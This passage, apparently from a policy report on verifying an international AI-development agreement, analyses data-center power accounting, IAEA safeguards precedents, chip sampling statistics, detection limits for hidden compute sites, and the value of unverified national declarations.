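| The servers ran at nearly full power all month | Meters on the racks, and logs of the computing jobs |
| Hot weather or a fault made the cooling work harder | A separate cooling meter, and a lower draw on cool nights |
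| The building also holds ordinary servers | A walk through the halls, and a meter on each hall |
| New chips arrived after the last update | Delivery notices with matching serial numbers |
| The meter is wrong, or a neighbour shares the line | A second meter, and the utility's wiring plan |
| Orrin is hiding chips | Unlisted serial numbers, unexplained network cables, or sales records for chips it never registered |

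The first explanation is quite plausible. With $c$ at 1.2, the declared chips would draw 12 megawatts if the servers averaged 98 percent of their maximum power. A good test would be to switch off the declared racks one row at a time and watch the site's meter. If the site still drew several megawatts after the last row was off and the cooling had slowed, something other than the declared racks would be using that power.

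Power accounting can also miss cheating. If Orrin ran its servers at 70 percent of maximum power, it could hide 3,000 chips and still draw only 11 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it is even harder to tell from electricity use what the chips are doing. It also suggests that more physical access can often make up for weak technical methods. In Orrin's case, counting the chips would settle the question better than a more precise meter.

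### Why one mismatch proves little

Suppose that 2 percent of sites are violating the agreement, and that power accounting finds a mismatch at 90 percent of violators and 20 percent of honest sites (all invented rates). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a site with a mismatch is a violator:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.20} \approx 0.08$$

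Out of 1,000 sites, 20 are violators. A mismatch appears at 18 of them and at 196 of the 980 honest sites, so only about 8 percent of the 214 sites with a mismatch are violators. A mismatch is therefore enough reason to question a site, but not to accuse it. The test is better at clearing sites, since only two of the 786 sites without a mismatch are violators.

A second sign changes the odds greatly if it is independent of the first. Suppose inspectors also check suppliers' records for chips that the operator never registered, and find some at 70 percent of violators but only 5 percent of honest sites. Of the 214 sites with a power mismatch, about 13 violators and 10 honest sites would also show this second sign. A site with both signs would have about a 56 percent chance of being a violator.

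A thermal image showing that the site gives off more heat than expected would add almost no evidence about why its power draw is high. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so any cause of the higher power draw, innocent or not, would also raise the heat.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption that 2 percent of sites are cheating, a figure nobody could know. A rival government that thought the figure was 20 percent would put the chance of a violation after one mismatch at 53 percent. Two governments could therefore reason correctly from the same power bill and still disagree about whether it was alarming. Violators who knew the expected range would also try to keep their power use inside it, so far fewer than 90 percent of them would show a mismatch.

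### Small gaps and voluntary corrections

With 196 honest sites in every 1,000 showing a mismatch, a verification body would need a materiality threshold, below which it records a gap but does not pursue it. A percentage threshold would allow too large a gap at large sites, as it would for notices of expansion. A fixed limit of 16 H100-equivalents would match the size of cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves undeclared.

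An owner could exploit this limit by hiding 15 chips at each of 50 sites. That makes 750 chips, enough to complete a prohibited run in about 39 days. The body should therefore add up small gaps by owner and by country, and investigate a few of them chosen at random.

Honest counting mistakes should go in both directions, so a site that declares slightly too few chips ten quarters in a row looks suspicious. If each quarter's error were equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance once in 1,024 times. But among 1,000 honest sites, about one would still do it, and a growing site that registers deliveries late will always declare too few. Inspectors should check how the operator keeps its records before they suspect fraud.

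Owners also need a reason to report their own errors. Suppose a company finds 200 unregistered H100s in a storeroom. Reporting them would cost it $100,000 in staff time and extra inspections, and it thinks inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding the chips themselves. If it cares only about money, it will report them only if getting caught would cost more than $2 million. Confiscating the chips would be a large enough penalty, since they would be worth about $6 million at mid-2025 prices.

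The lenient treatment should end when inspectors ask about the chips, as with an amnesty for first declarations. Otherwise a state could keep amending its declaration under questioning, as Assad's government did. Syria's new government regained its rights about a month after its June amendment, which gives other states a reason to be honest. But it was admitting to the Assad government's weapons, which is much easier than admitting to its own.

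The draft requires a state that discovers a training run above the limits to halt and report it. But it also presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A government that found such a run at one of its own companies might keep quiet to avoid that presumption. An exception to the presumption for runs that a state reports before anyone asks would make this less likely.

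### When the accused state has a veto

Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve any challenge inspection, and the United States and China each have a veto on the Council. Either country could therefore block the inspection of a suspected hidden cluster on its own territory, such as one in Texas or Guizhou.

North Korea had no veto on the IAEA's board, and Syria had none at the OPCW, where members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights. The Security Council was much less useful in both cases. It only urged North Korea to reconsider, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria.

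Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The draft's council could not copy this rule because it has only two members, and excluding both would leave nobody to vote. The 15-member council in the parallel public version could copy it, but the United States and China might refuse to join an agreement in which other countries could outvote them.

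Either country could still reach its own conclusion after a veto. Scher and colleagues expect both to run their own verification alongside the joint effort, and their draft allows "Protective Actions" against dangerous development. If the council deadlocked, a suspicious government would have to either do nothing or take such action on its own evidence. That would be dangerous when starting estimates are as far apart as 2 and 20 percent.

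A yearly quota of inspections that need no approval would be safer. New START gave each side up to 18 a year. If the United States and China each had 50 for AI sites, neither could block a particular visit, and the cap would limit how much either could use inspections to harass the other. They would have to choose carefully which mismatches to inspect, though, because 1,000 sites would produce 214 at the rates assumed above.

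## Judging whether a declaration is correct and complete

Inspectors could resolve every mismatch at the sites a state has declared and still know nothing about a site it left out. A verification body must eventually tell governments whether a declaration is correct and complete. The IAEA does this every year for most countries, but for its first two decades of comprehensive safeguards it hardly tried to determine whether declarations were complete.

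### Looking where the state points

Negotiators drew up the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements in 1970 and 1971. For the next 20 years, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time. They also looked for secret production inside those facilities, particularly at research reactors, but not elsewhere in the country.

The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 ended this approach. That September, the IAEA's board and its General Conference of all member states asked the agency to check that South Africa's inventory was complete as well as correct. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all of a state's nuclear material was under safeguards, and a year later it insisted on the same for North Korea.

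At the end of 1993, IAEA staff began Programme 93+2, a plan to strengthen the whole safeguards system. They sorted their proposals into measures that existing agreements allowed, such as evaluating a country as a whole, and measures that needed a new legal instrument. In 1995 the IAEA's board confirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations. The measures that needed a new legal instrument became the Additional Protocol of 1997.

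### Was the duty there from the start?

Laura Rockwood, who was responsible for the IAEA's legal work on safeguards until 2013, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency always had a duty to check completeness. The model agreement gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. The negotiators considered and rejected limiting inspections "solely" to material that the state had reported. The board's decisions on South Africa and North Korea also came before anyone had proposed the Protocol, so the agency's authority to check completeness cannot have come from it.

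Some states maintain that a country without a Protocol owes the agency access only to what it has declared. They say that the early decisions concerned particular countries, and that the board took some of them merely by accepting a chairman's summary. They also ask why anyone needed a Protocol if the agency already had the authority. Rockwood replies that the original agreements imposed the duty but provided few tools for carrying it out. A milder objection is that inspectors may follow up signs of undeclared work but may not go looking for them. Rockwood answers that inspectors are unlikely to find anything if they don't look.

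Rockwood's reading of the text is better, although she is defending her own work. The critics' best evidence is that for 20 years the agency acted as if its job was limited to the declared sites. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its parties have applied it. Rockwood calls this a matter of practice, not of law, but concedes that the narrower reading was the conventional one at the time.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this argument by adding a sentence or two to the text. It should require the verification body to check that declarations are complete, and allow it to search for undeclared sites without first having evidence that any exist.

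### "All" or "declared"

Each year, the IAEA concludes for some states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which is the broader conclusion, and for others only that "declared nuclear material" did. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) explains that the narrower conclusion requires "no indication" that the state diverted declared material. The broader one also requires no indication of undeclared material or activities, and the agency draws it only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

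The first two figures below, for 2025, appear in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), and the Egyptian outlet elbalad.news reported the rest:

| Conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material did (Protocol in force, evaluation unfinished) | 63 |
| Declared material did (no Protocol in force) | 32 |
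| No conclusion (outdated terms for states with little material) | 11 |
| No conclusion (no comprehensive agreement in force) | 3 |

So fewer than half of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements received the broader conclusion.

The 11 states in the fourth row have an old form of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement that suspends most checks in countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for such states, because it considers the evidence insufficient. A table by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows that this affected 15 states in 2024 and none the year before. The number rose because the IAEA changed its practice, and nothing suggests that those 15 states had done anything wrong.

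An AI verification body would face the same problem, because many countries would declare no covered clusters. For these countries, the body could only check whether they had left anything out. If the agreement excused them from visits to save money, the body could not honestly say whether their declarations were complete.

The IAEA has never drawn the broader conclusion for the United States or China. As nuclear-weapon states, they accept checks only at facilities that the agency selects from lists they provide. In 2024, the agency's conclusion for all five nuclear-weapon states covered material at ten facilities in total. An AI agreement would need a judgement on whether the US and Chinese declarations are complete, and nuclear inspectors have no experience of making that judgement for either country.

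### Years of evaluation

Before the IAEA draws the broader conclusion, its staff evaluate everything they know about a state's nuclear activities, visit extra locations where necessary and deal with every anomaly and inconsistency. They record their reasoning in a state evaluation report, which senior managers review. Besides making the consistency checks described earlier, evaluators confirm that closed facilities really are closed, according to Richard Hooper's article for the IAEA. They also examine every plausible way the state could get material for a bomb, including misuse of a declared plant.

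Receiving the broader conclusion can take many years. The United Arab Emirates and Morocco both had Protocols in force in 2018 but were still waiting for it. Morocco first received it for 2024. Rasheed reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the UAE has now received it four years in a row, which puts its first at 2022. The number of states with the broader conclusion rose only from 70 to 75 between 2018 and 2025.

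Part of the delay is outside the agency's control. Hooper notes that checking a first declaration may require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide, so a slow or reluctant government can hold up the process. A single unresolved question is also enough to prevent the agency from concluding that the declaration is correct and complete.

An AI verification body could not spend four years evaluating a country's declaration before reaching a conclusion. The world's stock of AI chips may more than double in 2026 alone, so by the end, most of the country's chips would have been made after the evaluation began. The body should publish an early, limited conclusion and extend it as its evidence improves.

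The IAEA also rewards states that receive the broader conclusion with fewer inspections. Plutonium in used reactor fuel can't be used in a bomb until someone separates it, so if inspectors are confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, they can check the fuel once a year instead of every three months. Hooper points out that this reasoning does not apply to material that is ready for a weapon. It would not apply to AI chips either, because an H100 in a declared data center could be misused without further processing. A finding that a country has no secret sites would therefore be a poor reason to visit its declared ones less often.

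### How a conclusion lapses

The broader conclusion covers a single year, and a state can lose it without breaking any rule. The agency drew it for Ukraine for 2018. According to the European Union, the agency was "again" unable to do so for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a weapons programme.

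Iran is a more serious case. The agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. The head of the IAEA (2026) told the board that this material includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that inspectors have been unable to verify since June 2025. Iran replied to the agency in February that the attacks on the country had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026).

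A government could make the same argument, perhaps sincerely, after an attack on its data centers. An AI agreement therefore needs a finding of "no conclusion" separate from a finding of violation. Otherwise the body would have to either accuse a country like Ukraine of a violation or vouch for material it could not see.

### Judging the state as a whole

Once inspectors evaluate a country as a whole, they can also treat countries differently. The IAEA calls this the state-level concept. Two countries with identical reactors may get different numbers of visits because the agency knows more about one of them or has fewer unresolved questions about it.

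In 2012 Russia began to oppose the idea, and several other states shared some of its concerns. They feared that the agency's staff would make political and subjective judgements about countries. They wanted definitions of terms such as "safeguards-relevant information", and they objected that the staff were acting without the board's approval. The agency's head responded with an 11-page report in August 2013. The board "took note" of the report without approving or rejecting it, and waited for a longer one.

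Rockwood found Russia's opposition surprising because Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. The agency went ahead despite the dispute, and by the end of 2018 it had state-level plans for 130 countries, which held 97 percent of the nuclear material in states with comprehensive agreements.

States can still reasonably fear that the judgement will be political, because evaluators use information from other governments that the state concerned may be unable to examine or rebut. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, acknowledged in 1991 that governments might offer information for ulterior motives, but he thought refusing all of it would be a worse mistake. The problem would be worse for AI, because much of the evidence about hidden Chinese data centers would come from American intelligence, and much of the evidence about hidden American ones would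 come from Chinese intelligence.

One way to limit the damage would be to use a formula based on each country's declared chips to set its minimum number of inspections. Evaluators could add inspections but would have to give the country written reasons for each one. This would cost more than the IAEA's method, since inspectors would keep visiting countries that nobody suspects.

### Sampling what a state has declared

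Checking correctness is largely a matter of statistics. If a fraction $f$ of the chips on a state's list is missing and inspectors pick $n$ chips at random, the probability that they find at least one gap is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

For the earlier example of 300 checks with 1 percent missing, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips the state has, as long as it has far more than 300. But it rises as the share of chips missing falls, from about 30 checks if 10 percent are missing to about 3,000 if 0.1 percent are.

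If all 300 chips are found, the body can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 1 percent of the declared chips are missing. In a country that has declared 10 million H100s, that could still mean about 100,000 missing chips. The body should therefore report this upper limit as a number of chips as well as a percentage.

Inspectors will also be tempted to save on travel by checking many chips at a few sites, which can leave them likely to miss a shortfall concentrated at other sites. Three hundred chips picked at random from a whole country might be at 200 different sites, so visiting ten sites and checking 30 chips at each would be much cheaper. Suppose that a country has 1,000 sites of equal size, and that 20 of them are each missing half their declared chips while the rest are missing none. The country is missing 1 percent of its chips, but ten sites picked at random have only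 about an 18 percent chance of including any of those 20. The formula would greatly overstate what the inspectors had learned from their 300 checks.

Even a well-chosen sample of declared chips says nothing about undeclared sites.

### What gives away a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what might reveal an undeclared data center at different sizes. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must shed the same amount of heat, normally with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3 percent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside one this small would stand out in a satellite image.

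A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

Other detection methods have similar limits. An AI data center uses electricity steadily day and night, but so do smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, and a secret site could generate its own power. Intercepting communications reveals little, because chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building. Sensors in the ground can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even from an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country.

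Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state was actively hiding a site, they think investigators could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a larger site would be difficult but not impossible to hide.

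The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, as its source acknowledges. For that study, Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 that looks for data centers in satellite images. It identified every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the results do not show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the program starts to fail. The sample is also so small that a program able to find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better, but they do not publish their results.

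These limits are a serious problem for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which covers anything above 16 H100-equivalents. Even a hidden site with 100 H100-equivalents could complete a prohibited run in under ten months. An agreement that prohibited only runs above $10^{27}$ operations, as *A Narrow Path* proposes, would be much easier to verify, because even a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to complete a prohibited run.

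### What "no indication" is worth

A search that finds nothing can be good evidence that nothing is hidden. Critics of the IAEA's broader conclusion sometimes object that nobody can prove a negative, and Blix accepted that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. But in early 2003 the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and Iraq had not. Finding nothing was much weaker evidence before 1991, when inspectors checked only declared sites.

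The value of finding nothing depends on how good the search was. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a country has a hidden site, and $d$ the probability that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the remaining probability is

$$P(\text{hidden site} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 10 percent (an invented figure) and a search finds nothing. If the search would have found 90 percent of such sites, $p$ falls to about 1 percent. If it would have found only 20 percent, $p$ falls to about 8 percent, and governments have learned little. A single sentence covering sites of every size would hide this difference.

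### Wording by size

An AI verification body could therefore draw separate conclusions for different sizes. This draft assumes that it has had the access it asked for and has resolved every serious mismatch:

| Subject | Wording the body could defend |
|---|---|
| Declared chips | "At 95 percent confidence, less than 1 percent of declared chips are missing, or at most [number] chips." |
| Undeclared sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents | "We found no indication of such a site and consider one unlikely, but we cannot exclude a well-hidden one." |
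| 10,000 to 100,000 | "We found no indication of such a site. We would probably have found one that nobody was hiding, but we could have missed a hidden one." |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | "We found no indication of such a site, but we could easily have missed one." |
| 16 to 1,000 | "We draw no conclusion about undeclared sites of this size." |

If the state blocked access, the body would draw no conclusion on any row that depended on that access. A good chip balance could strengthen the conclusions in the lower rows by putting an upper limit on how many chips all the hidden sites together could contain. If interviews or informants gave the body good information about small sites, it could move those sites up a row but should have to explain why.

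Many governments would dislike this wording because they would want to tell their parliaments that a rival was complying, and the last row would look like an admission of failure. The body's staff would be under pressure to replace it with something like the IAEA's "all", which would be misleading for an agreement with a threshold of 16.

A better objection is that a cheating state could learn from the table how small to make a secret site. But Koopmanschap and Barten have already published roughly the same limits, and a government capable of building a secret data center could work them out for itself. The body should keep confidential its exact detection rates and any method that works better than outsiders expect. It could then leave the wording of a row unchanged even after its inspectors became much better at finding sites of that size.

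## Declaring what nobody can yet check

Nobody could verify some of the data when a state declared it. Inspectors have no reliable way to find a hidden cluster of 100 chips, and before an agreement exists there are no inspectors. A state could leave a secret site out of its declaration and expect nobody to notice that year. There is still a good case for asking states to declare such sites, because other governments might discover the omission later.

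Suppose Lorvia, the invented country, publishes two sentences. The first is "Lorvia is committed to the responsible and transparent use of computing power." The second is "On 31 December, Lorvia had 22 sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, listed below, and no others." Three years later, an engineer leaves the country with photographs of a 23rd site of that size that was running on that date. The photographs prove the second sentence false, but no evidence she could bring would disprove the first. The date matters as much as the number, because without it Lorvia could say that it built the extra site later.

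*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to look for secret data centers without the suspected state's permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial records. One precedent it cites shows why specific figures help. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were too high. They could not have done this if China had reported only that its economy was doing well.

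A state that tells a specific lie also has to keep it consistent with everything else it reports, as with the Additional Protocol's overlapping declarations. Lorvia's officials would have to tell each new minister about the lie or deceive them too. If a named official signs the declaration, a court or a later government can ask what she knew, so she has a reason to check the figures before signing.

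Declaring chips before anyone can check the declaration also benefits honest states. If Lorvia declares its chips now and joins an agreement in five years, inspectors can start from a dated inventory and ask what happened to each batch. Without that inventory, Lorvia may have to rely on old invoices to explain missing chips.

### When a lie does not pay

Lying is a bad bet if

$$P \times C > G$$

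where $P$ is the chance of exposure, $C$ is what exposure would cost the state and $G$ is what it gains from the lie. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent a year (an invented rate) and the years are independent, the chance over five years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^5 \approx 0.41$$

or 41 percent. Exposure would then have to cost about 2.4 times the gain to make the lie a bad bet. Over a single year, it would have to cost ten times the gain.

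If 100 people know a secret and each has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it gets out that year is about 10 percent. With ten people, the chance falls to 1 percent a year, or 5 percent over five years. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to evade whistleblowers.

The chances of exposure in different years are probably not independent, because a site that is well hidden this year will probably be well hidden next year. Suppose half of all secret sites have an 18 percent yearly chance of exposure and the other half have a 2 percent chance. The average chance in the first year is still 10 percent, but over five years it is 36 percent instead of 41. More importantly, a government that knows its site is one of the well-hidden ones faces only about a 10 percent chance of exposure over those five years.

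The condition also fails if the state benefits from cheating before it is exposed. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in about three days (on the same 16-bit assumptions). If the chance of exposure is 10 percent a year, the chance in three days is below 0.1 percent. Later punishment might still deter the state, unless the new model made it strong enough to ignore it. Unverified declarations are therefore better at discouraging a slow build-up of chips than a single dangerous run.

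Exposure also doesn't deter anyone if it has no consequences. Libya's undeclared chemical weapons came to light after Gaddafi had lost power, when he could no longer be punished for the omission. At talks on biological weapons, delegates asked whether scientific advisers' declarations of interest would be "toothless" without sanctions. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, answered that an inaccurate one can damage an expert's reputation and future funding. That works for experts because they need new appointments, but a powerful government that its rivals already distrust has less to lose.

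A large data center is usually legal before an agreement takes effect, so a government that wants to hide one can also file nothing instead of lying. Two existing systems of unverified reports show how often states fail to report.

### Reports on biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports to reduce suspicion. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the reports now cover research laboratories, defence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, vaccine factories and past work on weapons.

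Participation was poor for decades. No more than half of the members reported in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024). The number of members reporting reached 104 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about 60 percent of members. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had reported for that year's round. Thirty-five had never filed a report, down from 62 in 2020.

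Few people read the reports. At a 2024 workshop, the support unit surveyed about 60 of the officials who handle them for their governments. Only 7 percent regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 59 percent rarely or never did, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). About 65 percent of the 2025 reports were closed to the public, so outside researchers could not read those. A government is unlikely to face consequences for a false entry in a report that nobody else reads.

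Such a system can fail badly, as it did with the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention but secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme. Its early reports did not disclose the programme, and the forms did not at first cover weapons work. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1991 the convention's members added a form on past offensive programmes, and in 1992 Russia used it to admit to a programme that had run from 1946 until March 1992.

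The admission left out a great deal. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's main agency, moved to the United States later in 1992 and described a much larger effort than Russia had acknowledged. The US government has complained for years that Russia's reports do not show whether it destroyed or converted everything the programme left behind.

Defectors revealed the programme, and a new government in Moscow had its own reasons to break with the past, so the reports deserve little credit for its exposure. But in answering a direct question on the new form, Russia put dates on record that other governments could compare with what defectors told them. Russia faced few consequences from the exposure. It agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain in September 1992, and the visits stopped within a few years.

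Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told members in 2025 that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Members still disagree about whether filing is voluntary, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), and some want to make it compulsory. Longer forms would reveal more but probably bring in fewer reports. Bhutan argued that small states lack staff more than political will. Many of the responsible officials have no legal power to demand data from other agencies, and a government without a compute register would have the same problem.

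Preparing a declaration has some value at home even if nobody abroad reads it. CBW Events notes that preparing a report can help a government carry out the convention. A first compute declaration would similarly make officials find out who owns the country's chips.

### China's missing plutonium figures

In late 1997 nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, told the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines for managing plutonium. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* lists all nine. Under the guidelines, known by their document number, INFCIRC/549, each state publishes a yearly figure for its civil plutonium. The IAEA circulates the figures but does not verify them.

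China declared 13.8 kilograms of separated civil plutonium for the end of 2010 and 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016. It sent the second figure in September 2017, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). It then filed nothing for 2017 to 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* noted in 2021 that delays of up to a year are not unusual among the nine states, but such delays do not explain seven missing reports.

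Some analysts link the end of China's reports to its nuclear build-up. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, notes that China began expanding its plutonium production capacity shortly before the reports stopped. Leaving political risks aside, it estimates that civilian plants could supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s. Even at 4 kilograms each, half of what the IAEA assumes a bomb needs, 100 warheads would take 400 kilograms, about ten times China's last declared stock.

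This is an estimate of what China could do, and the missing reports do not show that it has done so. They may be missing because China wanted to hide a military programme, keep its options open or avoid questions about plants that were running badly. China does not reject voluntary reporting in general. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it has filed its biological reports every year since 1988.

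The lapse supports the case for unverified declarations in two ways. Because China had been reporting regularly, other governments could see that it had stopped. Analysts also have a dated figure to start from when they use other evidence, such as the satellite images in another Sasakawa Peace Foundation study. But neither benefit led China to resume reporting, and a government that plans to hide its chips could stop reporting just as easily.

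### Cheap talk and false comfort

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. On the day Lorvia files, its declaration of 22 sites should not change anyone's estimate of whether a 23rd exists if Lorvia would have declared 22 either way. But that estimate can fall over time. Suppose a rival thought there was a 10 percent chance of a secret site, and that such a site would have a 10 percent chance of being exposed each year. Five years without exposure would lower the rival's estimate to about 6 percent. Much of this drop would come simply from no secret site having turned up. The declaration would contribute less, by letting people recognise a newly found site as one that Lorvia had left out.

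False reassurance is a more practical danger. A minister who receives a list of 22 sites may tell parliament that the country knows where Lorvia's chips are, and the intelligence service may move its analysts to other work. If Lorvia were cheating, it would then be less likely to be caught than if it had declared nothing. Labelling the figures "unverified" would help a little, though people tend to drop such labels when they repeat a number.

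The strongest objection is that the burden falls more heavily on open countries than on closed ones. In a country with a free press and independent courts, a lie might have a 30 percent chance of exposure each year, compared with 3 percent in a closed country (both figures are invented). Over five years, the chance of exposure would be 83 percent in the open country and 14 percent in the closed one. A penalty of twice the gain from lying would therefore deter the open country's government but not the closed one's. Honest mistakes would also come out sooner in the open country, and rivals could present them as lies.

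Supporters can reply that an open country gives away less by declaring, because much of the information is already public. That is true of big commercial sites but not of military ones. A better answer is to ask mainly for information that outsiders could disprove, if it were false, without help from inside the country. Satellites can photograph a large site in a closed country, and foreign exporters have records of the chips they sold to it. This reduces the imbalance without removing it, because a closed country can still use chips made at home or put a site underground.

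### What an early AI declaration should contain

An early voluntary declaration, like the volunteered data with which the staged path of Scher and colleagues could begin, should therefore be short and specific. Lorvia's might look like this:

| Entry | What could later prove it false |
|---|---|
| 1,205,000 AI chips on 31 December, listed by model, accurate to within 3 percent | Manufacturers' and distributors' sales records |
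| 22 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, with the province, operator and power capacity of each | Satellite images and electricity records |
| No other site of that size, including military sites | One counterexample, from a defector or an image |
| 250,000 chips imported and 40,000 exported during the year | Trading partners' figures |

Lorvia should also name the official responsible, explain how her office compiled the figures, promise to keep the underlying records for ten years, and give the date of the next declaration. A missed date would then be as visible as China's missing plutonium reports. If Lorvia wants to exclude its army's chips, it should say so, because a total with an unstated exclusion would be nearly impossible to disprove. Lorvia could keep exact locations in a sealed list.

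The 3 percent margin allows for honest mistakes, but it amounts to about 36,000 chips, enough for a large secret site. Lorvia should have to narrow the margin as its records improve. Asking for declarations of sites far below 10,000 H100-equivalents at this stage would mostly add work, because hardly anyone could expose an omission.

States that file declarations should also agree to meet every year to question one another's figures. In the survey of officials who handle the biological reports, 77 percent saw value in discussing the reports together. Each government could send its questions in writing before the meeting and publish the answers it received, so that a defector or sales record could later expose false answers as well as false declarations.
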